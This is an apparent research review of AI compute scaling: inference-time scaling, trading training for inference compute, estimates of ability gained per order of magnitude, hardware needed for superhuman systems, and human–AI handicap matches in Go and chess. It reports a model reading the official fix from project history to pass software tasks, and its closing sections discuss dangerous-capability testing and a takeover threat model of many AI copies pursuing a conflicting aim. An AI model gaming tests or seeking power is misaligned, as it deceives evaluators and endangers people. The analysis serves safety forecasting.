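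Costs have probably fallen faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, so a 1,000-fold fall would take three to four years. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and only 5 million that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found that the cost of reaching given scores on a broad index of benchmarks fell by a median of 73-fold a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold fall would take only 19 months. Benchmark costs may exaggerate the trend, since small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

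### Gains beyond the training budget

The o1 charts don't show how far the line continues. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes two possibilities. Gains may stop at the amount of compute a model used per task in training, or they may continue beyond it, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. Suppose a developer trains a model with reasoning chains of up to 100,000 tokens. With extrapolation, the model would keep improving as it used more tokens than that; otherwise, a million tokens would help no more than 100,000. The same distinction applies to other methods that a model learns, such as working in a team of agents.

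A single unusually long training task could make the maximum misleading, so Tillman sets the boundary lower. He chooses an amount of compute per task, here called C₀, so that tasks using less than C₀ account for 99% of the training compute. If nearly every training task used 10¹⁷ FLOP and one used 10²¹, the boundary would normally stay at 10¹⁷, because the model can't have learned much from one task.

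He then defines two measures of extrapolation. The ceiling is the multiple of C₀ at which performance stops rising. If a model improves up to 20 times C₀ and no further, its ceiling is 20. The slope compares gains beyond C₀ with those that the earlier trend predicts. If f(C) is that trend, the slope p at a larger budget C satisfies

performance at C = f(C₀) + p × [f(C) − f(C₀)]

Suppose a model scores 60% at C₀ and gains ten points with every tenfold increase in compute. On this trend, it would score 80% at 100 times C₀. If it scores 70% instead, the slope is 0.5.

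Tillman sees good evidence that o1 and R1, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gained nothing from computing beyond their training budgets. He thinks developers began to get past this limit only in the year before his essay, and perhaps only in some fields. He suspects many methods have ceilings between a thousand and a million, or no ceiling. He expects the highest ceilings in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can easily check its progress.

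In March 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that success at hacking tasks rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July, found that models solved about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. The newest models kept improving beyond 100 million. These results are consistent with extrapolation but can't prove it, because developers rarely publish how much compute their models used per task in training. A model that improves up to 100 million tokens may have been trained with budgets nearly that large.

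AISI also measured time horizons on hacking tasks, defined as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The horizon became seven times as long with twenty times the compute, so it grew as run-time compute to the power 0.65. That is close to the power of 0.62 inferred for training compute from the LLaMA models, though the tasks and required success rates differ.

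In AISI's comparison, newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, which is the steeper line Ord had hoped to see. Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent trend in the slope, and scores leveled off in every period he studied. But he combined results from many different models, so his curves partly reflect which models write the most. AISI's comparison is cleaner because it varied the token budget on the same tasks.

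Using more tokens doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, and little where feedback is weak. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that some plateaus come from the test itself, because an evaluator who limits the number of turns or the running time may stop a model that was still making progress.

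Spending per task can rise without models becoming less efficient. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes that models now take on larger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them, and distinguishes this from spending a larger share of the human cost on the same job. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose with the time a skilled person would take. It describes the relation as a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. Its round figures rise faster than that: thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's.

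### Longer problems and higher settings

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) measured how success falls as a problem gets longer. They tested five reasoning models, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The four simple tasks were adding up a list of numbers, checking whether brackets matched, deciding whether a string had an even or odd number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. Each model tried 100 random problems at each length, up to 500 items.

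The chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially with length, towards a floor that on some tasks reflected guessing. If the floor is zero, the formula is

p(n) = p₀ × e^(−n/ν)

where n is the number of items and ν is the length over which success drops to about 37% of its starting value p₀. On addition, ν rose from 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. A constant chance of error per item would produce the same curve, with an error rate of about 4% for the smallest model and 0.3% for the largest.

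Laber and colleagues estimated that ν grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.85. A model with ten times the parameters could therefore handle sums about five times as long. The exponent was also below 1 on the other tasks.

Among correct answers, the number of tokens grew with the length of the problem but hardly depended on the size of the model. A model ten times as large therefore used about ten times as much compute on each problem that both could solve. The results may not carry over to other models or to less mechanical work. The five models also came from different base models, so size wasn't the only difference between them.

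Most users control run-time compute through an effort setting, which adjusts how much a model reasons. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared these settings on eight models, keeping the tasks and instructions fixed. It used two sets of exam questions, in mathematics and science, and two sets of agent tasks, in software engineering and on the command line.

Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but they failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On 89 command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved five at "extra high" effort that it had failed at "high", and failed eight that it had solved. Much of this may be luck, because the researchers ran each agent task only once per setting. A model with an 80% chance of solving a task at either setting would solve it at the lower one and fail it at the higher one 16% of the time. Sun and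 colleagues examined four runs per task on another benchmark and found such reversals about as often as chance would produce. The results therefore show that extra effort doesn't guarantee success on a particular run, but they don't show that it makes a model worse at particular tasks.

The extra cost is better established. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on such software tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because it took twice as many steps and had to reread a growing context at each one. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. With it off, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna took four times as many steps as at low effort and cost 4.6 times as much.

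Some of the apparent gain came from the model looking up the answer. In the original software test, each project's history contained the official fix, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at the highest setting fell from 77% to 59%.

Sun and colleagues got better results by starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if the first attempt failed an outside check. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised Kimi K3's success rate on the command-line tasks from 73% to 84% and cut its cost by 30%. Across all the models and benchmarks, the method did at least as well as the highest setting, though not always more cheaply. Some of the benefit comes from having a second attempt, and the method needs a reliable checker.

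Newer tests show that the effect of higher effort depends on the model and the task. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, high effort raised an OpenAI model's score from 59.5% to 74% but lowered a Google Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8%. *Bench the Weights* (2026) gave seven models 25 minutes to find faults in neural networks and found no consistent benefit from higher effort. In *LOLPlay* (2026), where models played a video game in real time, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 36 tasks at low effort and six at high effort. The extra thinking may have made it react too late, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of delay.

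### Trading training for running time

If longer computation can make up for a weaker model, a developer can use less compute in training and more on each task. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied this tradeoff in Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides. The programs used AlphaZero, a method that combines a trained network with a search through possible moves. Jones found a simple relation between the amounts of training and play compute needed to reach a given strength. He was surprised that one could replace the other so easily, because play seemed to need much less compute than training. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

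Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended these experiments in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023). For weak players, about 40 times the search replaced ten times the training. Near perfect play, about 13 times the search replaced 40 times the training. The trade disappeared once a program played perfectly. They also examined language models and other methods, and estimated how much extra inference compute could replace training compute:

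| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks with a chain of steps or easier subtasks | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap automatic checks | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They had seen the last of these rates only in programming problems and formal proofs. The estimate for most language tasks excludes tasks that depend on particular facts, because reasoning longer can't give a model a fact it never learned.

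Each method of trading more inference for less training stops working at some point. Combining several usually saves less than the sum of their separate savings, because they often help in the same way. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says that the trade often works over only a few orders of magnitude. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord estimates that one order of magnitude more inference compute is equivalent to between half an order and one order of magnitude more pretraining compute, but he bases this on the same two studies.

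Ruiloba Portilla checked the estimate against newer models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as much needed 111,300. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. He also counted tokens rather than compute. If the weaker models were smaller, as the square-root rule suggests, each of their tokens took about a third as much compute, so they used only four to five times as much compute to reach the same score.

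The gain from each additional token varies between tasks, even within one family of models. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight OpenAI models, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much per additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service agents.

To show why repeated attempts favour small models trained for longer, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* adds a fourth term to the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

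L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ, with k = C_inf/2N

Here k is the number of attempts and C_inf is the inference compute available per answer token, summed over all attempts. For a fixed C_inf, a model with a tenth of the parameters gets ten times as many attempts. In the simplified mathematical model in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), further training makes each additional attempt more useful, up to a limit. Until training reaches that limit, the best plan puts more compute into training than a fixed exchange rate between training and inference would imply.

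The best balance between training compute and compute per task also depends on how often people will use the model. Training GLM-5 took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a 50,000-token task takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Suppose Zhipu AI had used a tenth of the training compute and made up for it with 14 times as many tokens per task, at the same compute per token. It would have used less compute in total only if customers ran fewer than about 120 million such tasks. At the original length, those tasks would total 6 trillion tokens. For comparison, OpenRouter counted 164 trillion tokens across all models in one week. A company with many customers therefore does better to train more, while someone who wants a few very difficult results may do better to compute longer on each task.

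### The effect on hardware estimates

An estimate of the hardware needed for a given ability has to specify the task, the required success rate and the deadline. If GLM-5.3 generates 50 tokens a second per attempt, one attempt takes 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s and 20 attempts at once take 8 × 10¹³. The operator could also run the 20 attempts one after another on the hardware needed for one, and wait longer.

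Parallel attempts don't need more memory for the parameters, and the two servers that hold GLM-5.3 have room for nearly 600 attempts of 20,000 tokens each. If the model solves a problem once in 200 independent tries, those servers would have a 95% chance of solving it in a single batch. The smallest installation that can run the model can therefore do much more than one copy's success rate suggests, provided it can check the answers.

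If each piece of work takes 20 attempts, the estimated number of workers a cluster could replace falls to a twentieth.

Even with a large token budget, a model may do less computation than a person's brain does on the same task. AISI's best models could usually complete 14-hour tasks with 50 million tokens. At GLM-5.3's basic rate, that many tokens take 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. By Carlsmith's estimate, a brain does about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 14 hours, or about 12 times as much. The real difference could be much smaller, because AISI's best models may be several times larger than GLM-5.3 and long contexts add computation.

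## How many orders of magnitude separate human-level from clearly superhuman?

How much hardware a clearly superhuman system would need depends on how much ability each extra order of magnitude of compute adds. Two essays estimate this gain in terms of differences between people, and one estimate is nearly three times the other.

### Standard deviations per order of magnitude

In a Redwood Research essay, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute lets a company run three times as many copies of its AI, makes each copy 1.25 times as fast, and raises each copy's ability by 1.2 standard deviations within a profession.

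Greenblatt illustrates the scale with a profession of 2 million people whose ability is normally distributed. Someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th. Two standard deviations correspond to about 50,000th place, three to 2,700th, four to 63rd, and five to slightly better than the best person in the field. The best professional from 500 Earths would be six standard deviations above the median, and the best from 400,000 Earths would be seven above.

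He thinks the limit of human variation is between seven and nine standard deviations. A system that no human expert could match would therefore have to be two to four standard deviations past the best living person, which takes 1.7 to 3.3 orders of magnitude at his rate. His main example is a system about six standard deviations past the best person, which takes five orders of magnitude. Starting from the median professional instead of the best adds another four.

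Greenblatt also offers a simpler rule, in which each order of magnitude improves a system's rank 20-fold, for example from 1,000th to 50th. The two rules give very different estimates above the human range. Matching the best professional from a billion Earths takes about 2.5 orders of magnitude if each one raises ability by 1.2 standard deviations, but about 7 if each one improves rank 20-fold.

He thinks the rank rule may work better near the top of the human range but predicts improvement that is too slow beyond it. He bases this on his judgement about Go rather than on measurements. He guesses that the best Go program anyone could build with 10²⁵ FLOP would be three to eight orders of magnitude past the point where programs began to beat the best human. By the rank rule, that program would match the best player from somewhere between 8,000 and 26 billion Earths. He expects it to easily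 beat the best player from a billion Earths, which fits only the top of that range.

### Evidence from exams, Go and brains

The figure of 1.2 comes mainly from exams that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took. Greenblatt converted each model's percentile among human test-takers into standard deviations. GPT-4 was ahead by 1.9 in advanced high-school calculus, 1.2 on the American law-school admission test, 0.5 on the SAT, a college admission test, and 1.4 in the verbal part and 1.0 in the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate-school admission test. The average lead was 1.2. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude. The true rate may be higher, because GPT-4 had almost reached the top mark on at least one exam.

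OpenAI's first reasoning models also seem to have gained about one standard deviation per tenfold increase in compute. On programming contests and a mathematics exam for strong high-school students, o1 did about one standard deviation better than its preview version, and o3 did about one better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 took ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt finds a similar factor plausible for the step from the preview to o1. But he is counting compute for reinforcement learning. If that was a small part of total training compute, the total rose much less than tenfold, and the models gained well over one standard deviation per order of magnitude of total compute.

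Two other comparisons suggest faster returns. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without studying human games, went from about the level of the 1,000th best human to slightly above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. That is a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations from less than three times the compute, or roughly 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude of compute.

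Greenblatt gives several reasons to distrust this figure. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a network as training goes on, which can make a single run improve faster than a series of separate runs. A network of fixed size is also the wrong size for much of its training. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero apparently needed more compute to reach the same two levels, and he suspects that the original AlphaGo passed through the human range much more slowly. The program also searched through possible moves while playing, and without that search the rate might be closer to 1. He settles on 2 to 4 for Go.

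The other comparison uses brain size. Among people, a brain one standard deviation larger goes with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation of brain volume is about 12%, so a brain ten times as large would be 20 standard deviations above average. Extending the human trend that far would add six standard deviations of IQ.

But if brain size corresponds to model size, the square-root rule implies that a tenfold larger brain should get 100 times the training compute, which halves the rate to three. The figure could also be too high because ageing and harmful mutations may shrink brains and lower IQ by separate routes. It could be too low because people with larger brains don't get more experience to learn from. Greenblatt gives the comparison little weight, though it raises his estimate somewhat. Nobody has a brain 20 standard deviations above average, so the trend may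 not continue anywhere near that far.

### IQ points per order of magnitude

The LessWrong essay on logarithmic scaling estimates that each order of magnitude of effective training compute adds about 50 IQ points, with a range of 25 to 100. Fifty points is about 3.3 standard deviations, since IQ tests define one standard deviation as 15 points. The estimate comes from matching the S-shaped curve for a typical test question, which is about 50 IQ points wide, to the curve for a typical benchmark, which is about one order of magnitude wide.

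This estimate compares single questions with whole benchmarks. A benchmark contains easy and hard questions, so its curve should be wider than the curve for any single question. Correcting for this would raise the estimate above 50.

Actual IQ tests suggest the opposite. The TrackingAI project gives models questions kept offline, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as the essay assumes, that is also the gain per order of magnitude. The author treats it as a lower bound because models find some kinds of question much harder than a person with the same total score would. Their total score therefore rises more slowly than their ability at any one kind of question.

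A commenter doubted the essay's rate because today's small models don't seem 30 to 100 IQ points below the large models in the same family. The author replied that TrackingAI scores Claude Opus 5 at 130 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 113. Opus costs 2.5 times as much per token. If price reflects size and both models follow the square-root rule, Opus had about six times the training compute, and the essay's rate predicts a gap of 40 points. The actual gap of 17 implies about 21 points per order of magnitude of compute. Distillation may explain some of the shortfall.

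### Why the estimates disagree

Reaching six standard deviations past the best human takes 5 orders of magnitude at Greenblatt's rate, but only 1.8 at 50 IQ points per order of magnitude. Part of the disagreement could come from different reference populations. IQ compares a person with the general public, while Greenblatt's scale compares professionals with one another. Professionals probably vary less in intelligence than the public does, because schools and employers have already selected them. But if their standard deviation were 10 IQ points instead of 15, Greenblatt's rate would be 12 IQ points per order of magnitude, even further from 50. He also admits to mixing the two scales, since he takes standard deviations from exams such as the SAT and applies them within professions.

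Part of each tenfold gain in Greenblatt's rate also goes to more copies and higher speed. Three times the copies at 1.25 times the speed produce 3.75 times the output. If that used up a factor of 3.75 out of every 10, a factor of 2.7 would be left for quality. Gaining 1.2 standard deviations would then take only 0.43 orders of magnitude. That is 2.8 standard deviations per order of magnitude, close to the LessWrong figure of 3.3.

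But the exam results don't support this calculation. GPT-4 cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-3.5 when each was released, so none of its extra compute went into cheaper copies. It still gained only about one standard deviation per order of magnitude. Greenblatt's figure for extra copies is a separate guess about what better algorithms could do.

TrackingAI's 15 to 20 IQ points equal 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations, almost exactly Greenblatt's rate. Both figures come from tests that models took, while the 50-point figure depends on an analogy between the widths of two curves. The evidence therefore better supports a rate near one standard deviation on broad tests within the human range. No test has measured the rate above that range.

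*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues for faster gains at that level using the example of Albert Einstein. He was only somewhat better at reasoning than other leading physicists but achieved far more, it argues, and his brain didn't need three times as much training compute as theirs. If small changes to a brain can have such effects, a forecast based on compute alone could miss a sudden jump in capability.

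One commenter suggested that evolution never tuned most people for abstract physics, so a few lucky differences could make someone exceptional. Developers already tune AI models for abstract reasoning, which leaves less room for a similar jump. Another pointed out that whoever is slightly ahead makes the next discoveries, so a small lead in ability can bring fame.

### Converting the gap into hardware

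These rates are for training compute. Under the square-root rule, the compute needed to run each copy grows by half as many orders of magnitude. An increase of 5 orders of magnitude in training compute therefore raises the compute per copy by 2.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 300, and an increase of 1.8 raises it by 0.9, or a factor of about 8.

Suppose a model the size of GLM-5.3, whose parameters fit on ten H100s, matched the best human experts. The table shows how many chips it would take to hold a model six standard deviations better, assuming total and active parameters grow in proportion.

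| Ability gained per order of magnitude | Orders of training compute | Running compute per token | H100s to hold the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 standard deviations | 5 | 300 times | 3,000 |
| 25 IQ points | 3.6 | 60 times | 600 |
| 50 IQ points | 1.8 | 8 times | 80 |
| 4 standard deviations (AlphaGo Zero) | 1.5 | 6 times | 60 |
| 100 IQ points | 0.9 | 3 times | 30 |

At $40,000 a chip, 3,000 H100s cost $120 million and 80 cost $3.2 million. Many companies could afford the second installation without anyone noticing.

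The operator would still run many copies on shared hardware. Two servers with 16 H100s have room for nearly 600 copies of GLM-5.3. If every hardware requirement grew 300-fold, 600 copies of the better model would share about 4,800 chips, an average of eight per copy. If the requirements grew only eightfold, about five copies would share each chip. The LessWrong essay makes a similar calculation for workers within the human range. Its figure of 50 IQ points for each tenfold increase in training compute corresponds to 100 points for each tenfold increase in running compute, so the chips that run a million workers with an IQ of 140 could run about 3 million with an IQ of 90.

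Better algorithms change these results, because the square-root rule applies to physical training compute. If three of the five orders of magnitude came from algorithms and two from chips, the compute needed to run the model would rise only tenfold, and 100 chips would hold it. If all five came from algorithms, the original ten chips might be enough.

Greenblatt expects even more. His essay covers only gains from software, and at his rates five orders of magnitude would let the same chips run about 240 times as many copies, each three times as fast. The fall in compute per token from GPT-3 to GLM-5 gives this some support. But GLM-5 also took more compute to train, and there may be a limit to how much ability a model of fixed size can hold.

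Even at the LessWrong essay's higher rate, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 orders of magnitude more effective training compute and about nine orders more training data. The author expects at most about five orders of compute from better chips, before they reach Landauer's limit on energy use, and about five from better algorithms. The remaining eight would have to come from more hardware and the power to run it. At Greenblatt's rate, which is 18 IQ points per order of magnitude if his standard deviations are worth 15 points each, the same increase would take 50 orders. Nobody knows whether an IQ of 1,000 means anything, since IQ tests have good data only up to about 145.

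### An informal estimate in chips

One forum commenter guessed the number of chips directly instead of making these conversions, assuming that 80 H100s match the computation of one person. (Matching a person's memory would take 800, but many copies could share them.) A system that beats people by just enough for a statistical test to detect would need ten times as much hardware. A system that people would struggle to contain might need 10,000 times as much. Nvidia was then making about two million H100s a year, enough for 25,000 human equivalents or 2,500 slightly superior systems. The commenter estimated that they would be enough for 200 of the strongest systems.

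That last figure doesn't follow from the others. Ten thousand times 80 is 800,000 chips per system, so two million chips could run only two or three systems. They could run 200 if each system needed 10,000 chips, but that is only 125 times the human figure.

By the square-root rule, a 125-fold increase in running compute corresponds to 4.2 orders of magnitude more training compute, or five standard deviations at Greenblatt's rate. A 10,000-fold increase corresponds to eight orders of magnitude, or nearly ten standard deviations. The 125-fold increase is therefore closer to what Greenblatt's rate implies for a clearly superhuman system. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 could run 170 such systems at 10,000 chips each (the 125-fold case), but only two at 800,000 chips each (the 10,000-fold case).

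The starting figure is probably too high as well. Eighty H100s are together rated at 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 80 times Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. The commenter had no confidence in the exact numbers and wanted to show that compute becomes the limiting factor once AI systems improve themselves. They added that regulators could therefore ignore single graphics cards and watch large clusters with fast links between chips. That advice makes sense on either reading, but not if a superhuman model fits on the 80 chips in the table, or on ten.

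### Measured distances in games

Games offer the only direct measurements of how far AI has moved past the best humans. Elo ratings are the usual measure of players' strength, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones found that each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points in Hex, enough to win about 95% of games against the weaker program. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time.

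Paul Christiano pointed out to Jones that a simple lottery gives the same odds. If each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins two-thirds of the time. Perhaps Hex programs have a pool of strategies that grows in proportion to compute, though Jones warned that the similarity might be a coincidence.

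Neumann and Gros (2022) found the same logarithmic rise in Elo for two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago, in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes these results as power laws in playing strength, meaning a program's odds of winning.

More compute stops improving a program once it plays perfectly. On a 9 × 9 Hex board, one gaming graphics card could train a program to that level in under three hours. How far a program can surpass people therefore depends partly on the game. In noughts and crosses, no program can surpass a careful adult, who can already play perfectly.

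Handicap games can measure how far a program is ahead of the best humans when even games are too one-sided. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo by two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap (the Chinese news site 观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (the newspaper 羊城晚报, 2026) values two stones at about 17 points. Shin lost the first game heavily after an unexpected early move (천, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*, 2026). He won the other two by 4.5 and 11.5 points by avoiding fights and protecting his lead.

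Most observers had expected him to lose, because KataGo had won overwhelmingly in earlier two-stone games against professionals. But the rules favoured him. He had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during his turns. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, a machine-written brief, reports that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 gaming cards, which is very little hardware by an AI company's standards.

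KataGo's main developer has estimated that the program is about two handicap stones stronger than the very best professionals in slow games, and thinks a gap of three or four stones is plausible against weaker professionals or in very fast games. KataGo might do better in handicap games with different training, because it has never learned which positions people find hard, and the developer thinks it plays too "honestly" against weaker opponents.

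Before Go programs were strong, players had a saying that a master would need three stones against God. If that is roughly right, KataGo's two-stone lead is already most of what perfect play would allow, so it may be less surprising for a program that Greenblatt's argument would place far outside the human range. Greenblatt was also describing even games and a program using much more compute. Still, the match shows that a person with a modest head start and plenty of time can sometimes beat a program that would otherwise almost never lose to him.

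In chess, a stronger player can give a weaker one a handicap by starting without a piece. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games in which the program started without a rook. Its opponents ranged from strong club players to an international master, with an average rating of 2166. Leela played quickly, running up to 12 games at once on a single RTX 5090, and still won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. In each loss, its opponent had an accuracy score of at least 97%. The Leela team estimates that a slow match would be even against an opponent rated about 2400 if Leela gave up a rook, and about 2600 (a strong grandmaster) if it gave up a knight.

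The gap is much wider in fast games. Kaufman reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook. Against top-50 grandmasters in blitz, Leela without a rook performed at a rating of about 2900, nearly 600 points above its level in the slow games. Over 60 moves, the slow games gave the human about 24 times as long to think, so each tenfold increase in human thinking time was worth a little over 400 Elo points.

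Even a much larger handicap isn't always enough in blitz. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the program started without its queen and its opponents started without a knight. Titled players played more than 400 games against it at the slower blitz speed. Only one, grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead, scoring 20–14. The organiser, grandmaster Larry Kaufman, expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every extra minute for the human.

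### Gaps differ between fields

A chess program's lead is not evidence of ability at other tasks, and general-purpose models are uneven too. OpenAI's models have begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, yet one of them scored 74% on CaveBench, the test of physical reasoning from images, even at high effort. Greenblatt thinks that by the time a model competes with the top experts in a profession, it may be far better than any human at some parts of the job.

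The LessWrong essay predicts that this unevenness will continue above human level. A developer can generate almost unlimited training problems in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. Computers can't check answers this way in geology, creative writing and urban planning, where new data may also require experiments or fieldwork. The author therefore expects a future system to be much further ahead of people in mathematics and programming than in these other fields. If so, an order of magnitude more compute would improve ability by different amounts in different fields, and a rate that Greenblatt measured on exams could be far too high for urban planning.

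The same lead in ability may also improve results more in some fields than in others. Greenblatt thinks the best AI researchers are so much more productive than typical ones that greater ability probably keeps raising productivity for some distance past the best human. In other fields, being six standard deviations better than the best person may hardly help. When a task needs many skills, the weakest one can limit the result. For example, a system that designs better experiments than any scientist but misreads its instruments still needs someone to check the readings.

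## At what point on the scale could AI become dangerous?

Logarithmic scaling seems to offer some protection. If every tenfold increase in compute adds only a fixed amount of ability, nobody can jump straight from the level of the best human experts to clearly superhuman systems. By the estimates in the previous section, crossing that gap takes one to five orders of magnitude more training compute. On the way, developers will build almost dangerous systems that may cause small accidents, or nearly pass a test of some harmful skill, while people can still switch them off. Companies and governments would then have until the next tenfold increase, or the one after, to respond.

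How much protection the gap between human-level and superhuman AI gives depends on where the danger starts. If only clearly superhuman systems are dangerous, people can use the whole gap to prepare. If human-level systems are dangerous, the only warning comes from subhuman systems.

The argument also assumes that harmful skills improve as gradually as scores on a capability index, and for long tasks they may not. Suppose that breaking into a certain network takes seven times as long as the tasks a model completes in half of its attempts. If a fatal mistake is equally likely in every hour of work, the model succeeds less than 1% of the time. In the LLaMA models, ten times the training compute corresponded to tasks about four times as long. At that rate, ten times the compute would raise the success rate to 30%, and a hundred times would raise it to 74%. A tester who counted only complete break-ins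 would see almost none, and then a serious threat after a tenfold increase in compute. Measuring partial progress would give an earlier warning.

Effective compute can also jump by two orders of magnitude at once if a new training method makes compute 100 times as productive. Logarithmic scaling does not prevent such a jump, because it describes what happens when the method stays the same. Something similar happened when OpenAI released o3 only 11 months after GPT-4o, with an improvement equivalent to using about 80 times as much pretraining compute.

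### Previewing the next model

After OpenAI released o1, a forum writer proposed a way for developers to get early warning of a future model's capabilities. A developer would give its current model 100 times as much inference compute to find out what a model trained with 100 times as much compute will be able to do.

Developers usually look for dangerous skills in a new model. Under the proposal, they would first ask the older model, which has already passed its safety tests, to attempt a dangerous design problem on paper. If the older model failed even with 100 times the compute, its successor should also fail at normal settings. Developers would then see each dangerous skill first in a model they already know, instead of finding several at once in an unfamiliar one. The test is also affordable. At GLM-5.3's price, 100 times the 50 million tokens that AISI allowed for a hacking task would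 cost about $22,000.

Giving a model 100 times the inference compute can preview a model trained with 100 times the compute only if the extra inference compute improves performance at least as much as the extra training compute would. The estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson make that doubtful. By these estimates, the preview would be about right at best on problems with a chain of steps. On most language tasks, it might take up to 10,000 times the inference compute, if inference compute could still substitute for training compute at that scale.

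The successor's users can also buy more inference compute. If they use 100 times the normal amount, a fair preview requires running the old model with at least 10,000 times the normal amount. Even that would probably underestimate the successor, because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do.

Some skills may be impossible for a model however much inference compute it uses. One critic said that no amount would let GPT-2 pass a hard mathematics exam. The forum writer replied that nobody had trained GPT-2 to reason at length. That is true, but it means that extra inference compute can preview a stronger model's abilities only if the two models were trained in similar ways.

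Another critic, comparing models with people, argued that if an able person solves a problem in a month, someone who has failed at it for 20 years is unlikely to succeed in 40. A third participant replied that on a logarithmic scale the fair comparison is between 100 months and 10,000 months, which no human has. By the second critic's estimate, though, a model writing 100 tokens a second works 300 times as fast as a person who produces one token a second for eight hours a day. At that rate, it could do 10,000 months of human work in under three years, but nobody knows whether it would still be making progress by then.

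The test is most useful when the model succeeds. If the current model solves the dangerous problem with 100 times the compute, its successor can very likely solve it with less. A failure is weaker evidence about what the successor can do, especially if the successor uses a new method. For some outcomes, such as an AI system trying to seize power, nobody can safely run the test.

### Many copies

Holden Karnofsky argues that AI would not need to be cleverer than people to defeat them. He estimates that the compute used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. If that many copies with human-level skills shared an aim that conflicted with ours, they would threaten civilisation.

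The ratio for today's models is much lower. The compute that trained GLM-5 could run about 270,000 copies for a year at ten tokens a second each. But a company can use more compute to run a model than it used to train it. Epoch AI's central estimate was that OpenAI could already run the equivalent of 7 million workers in 2025, on tasks its model could do.

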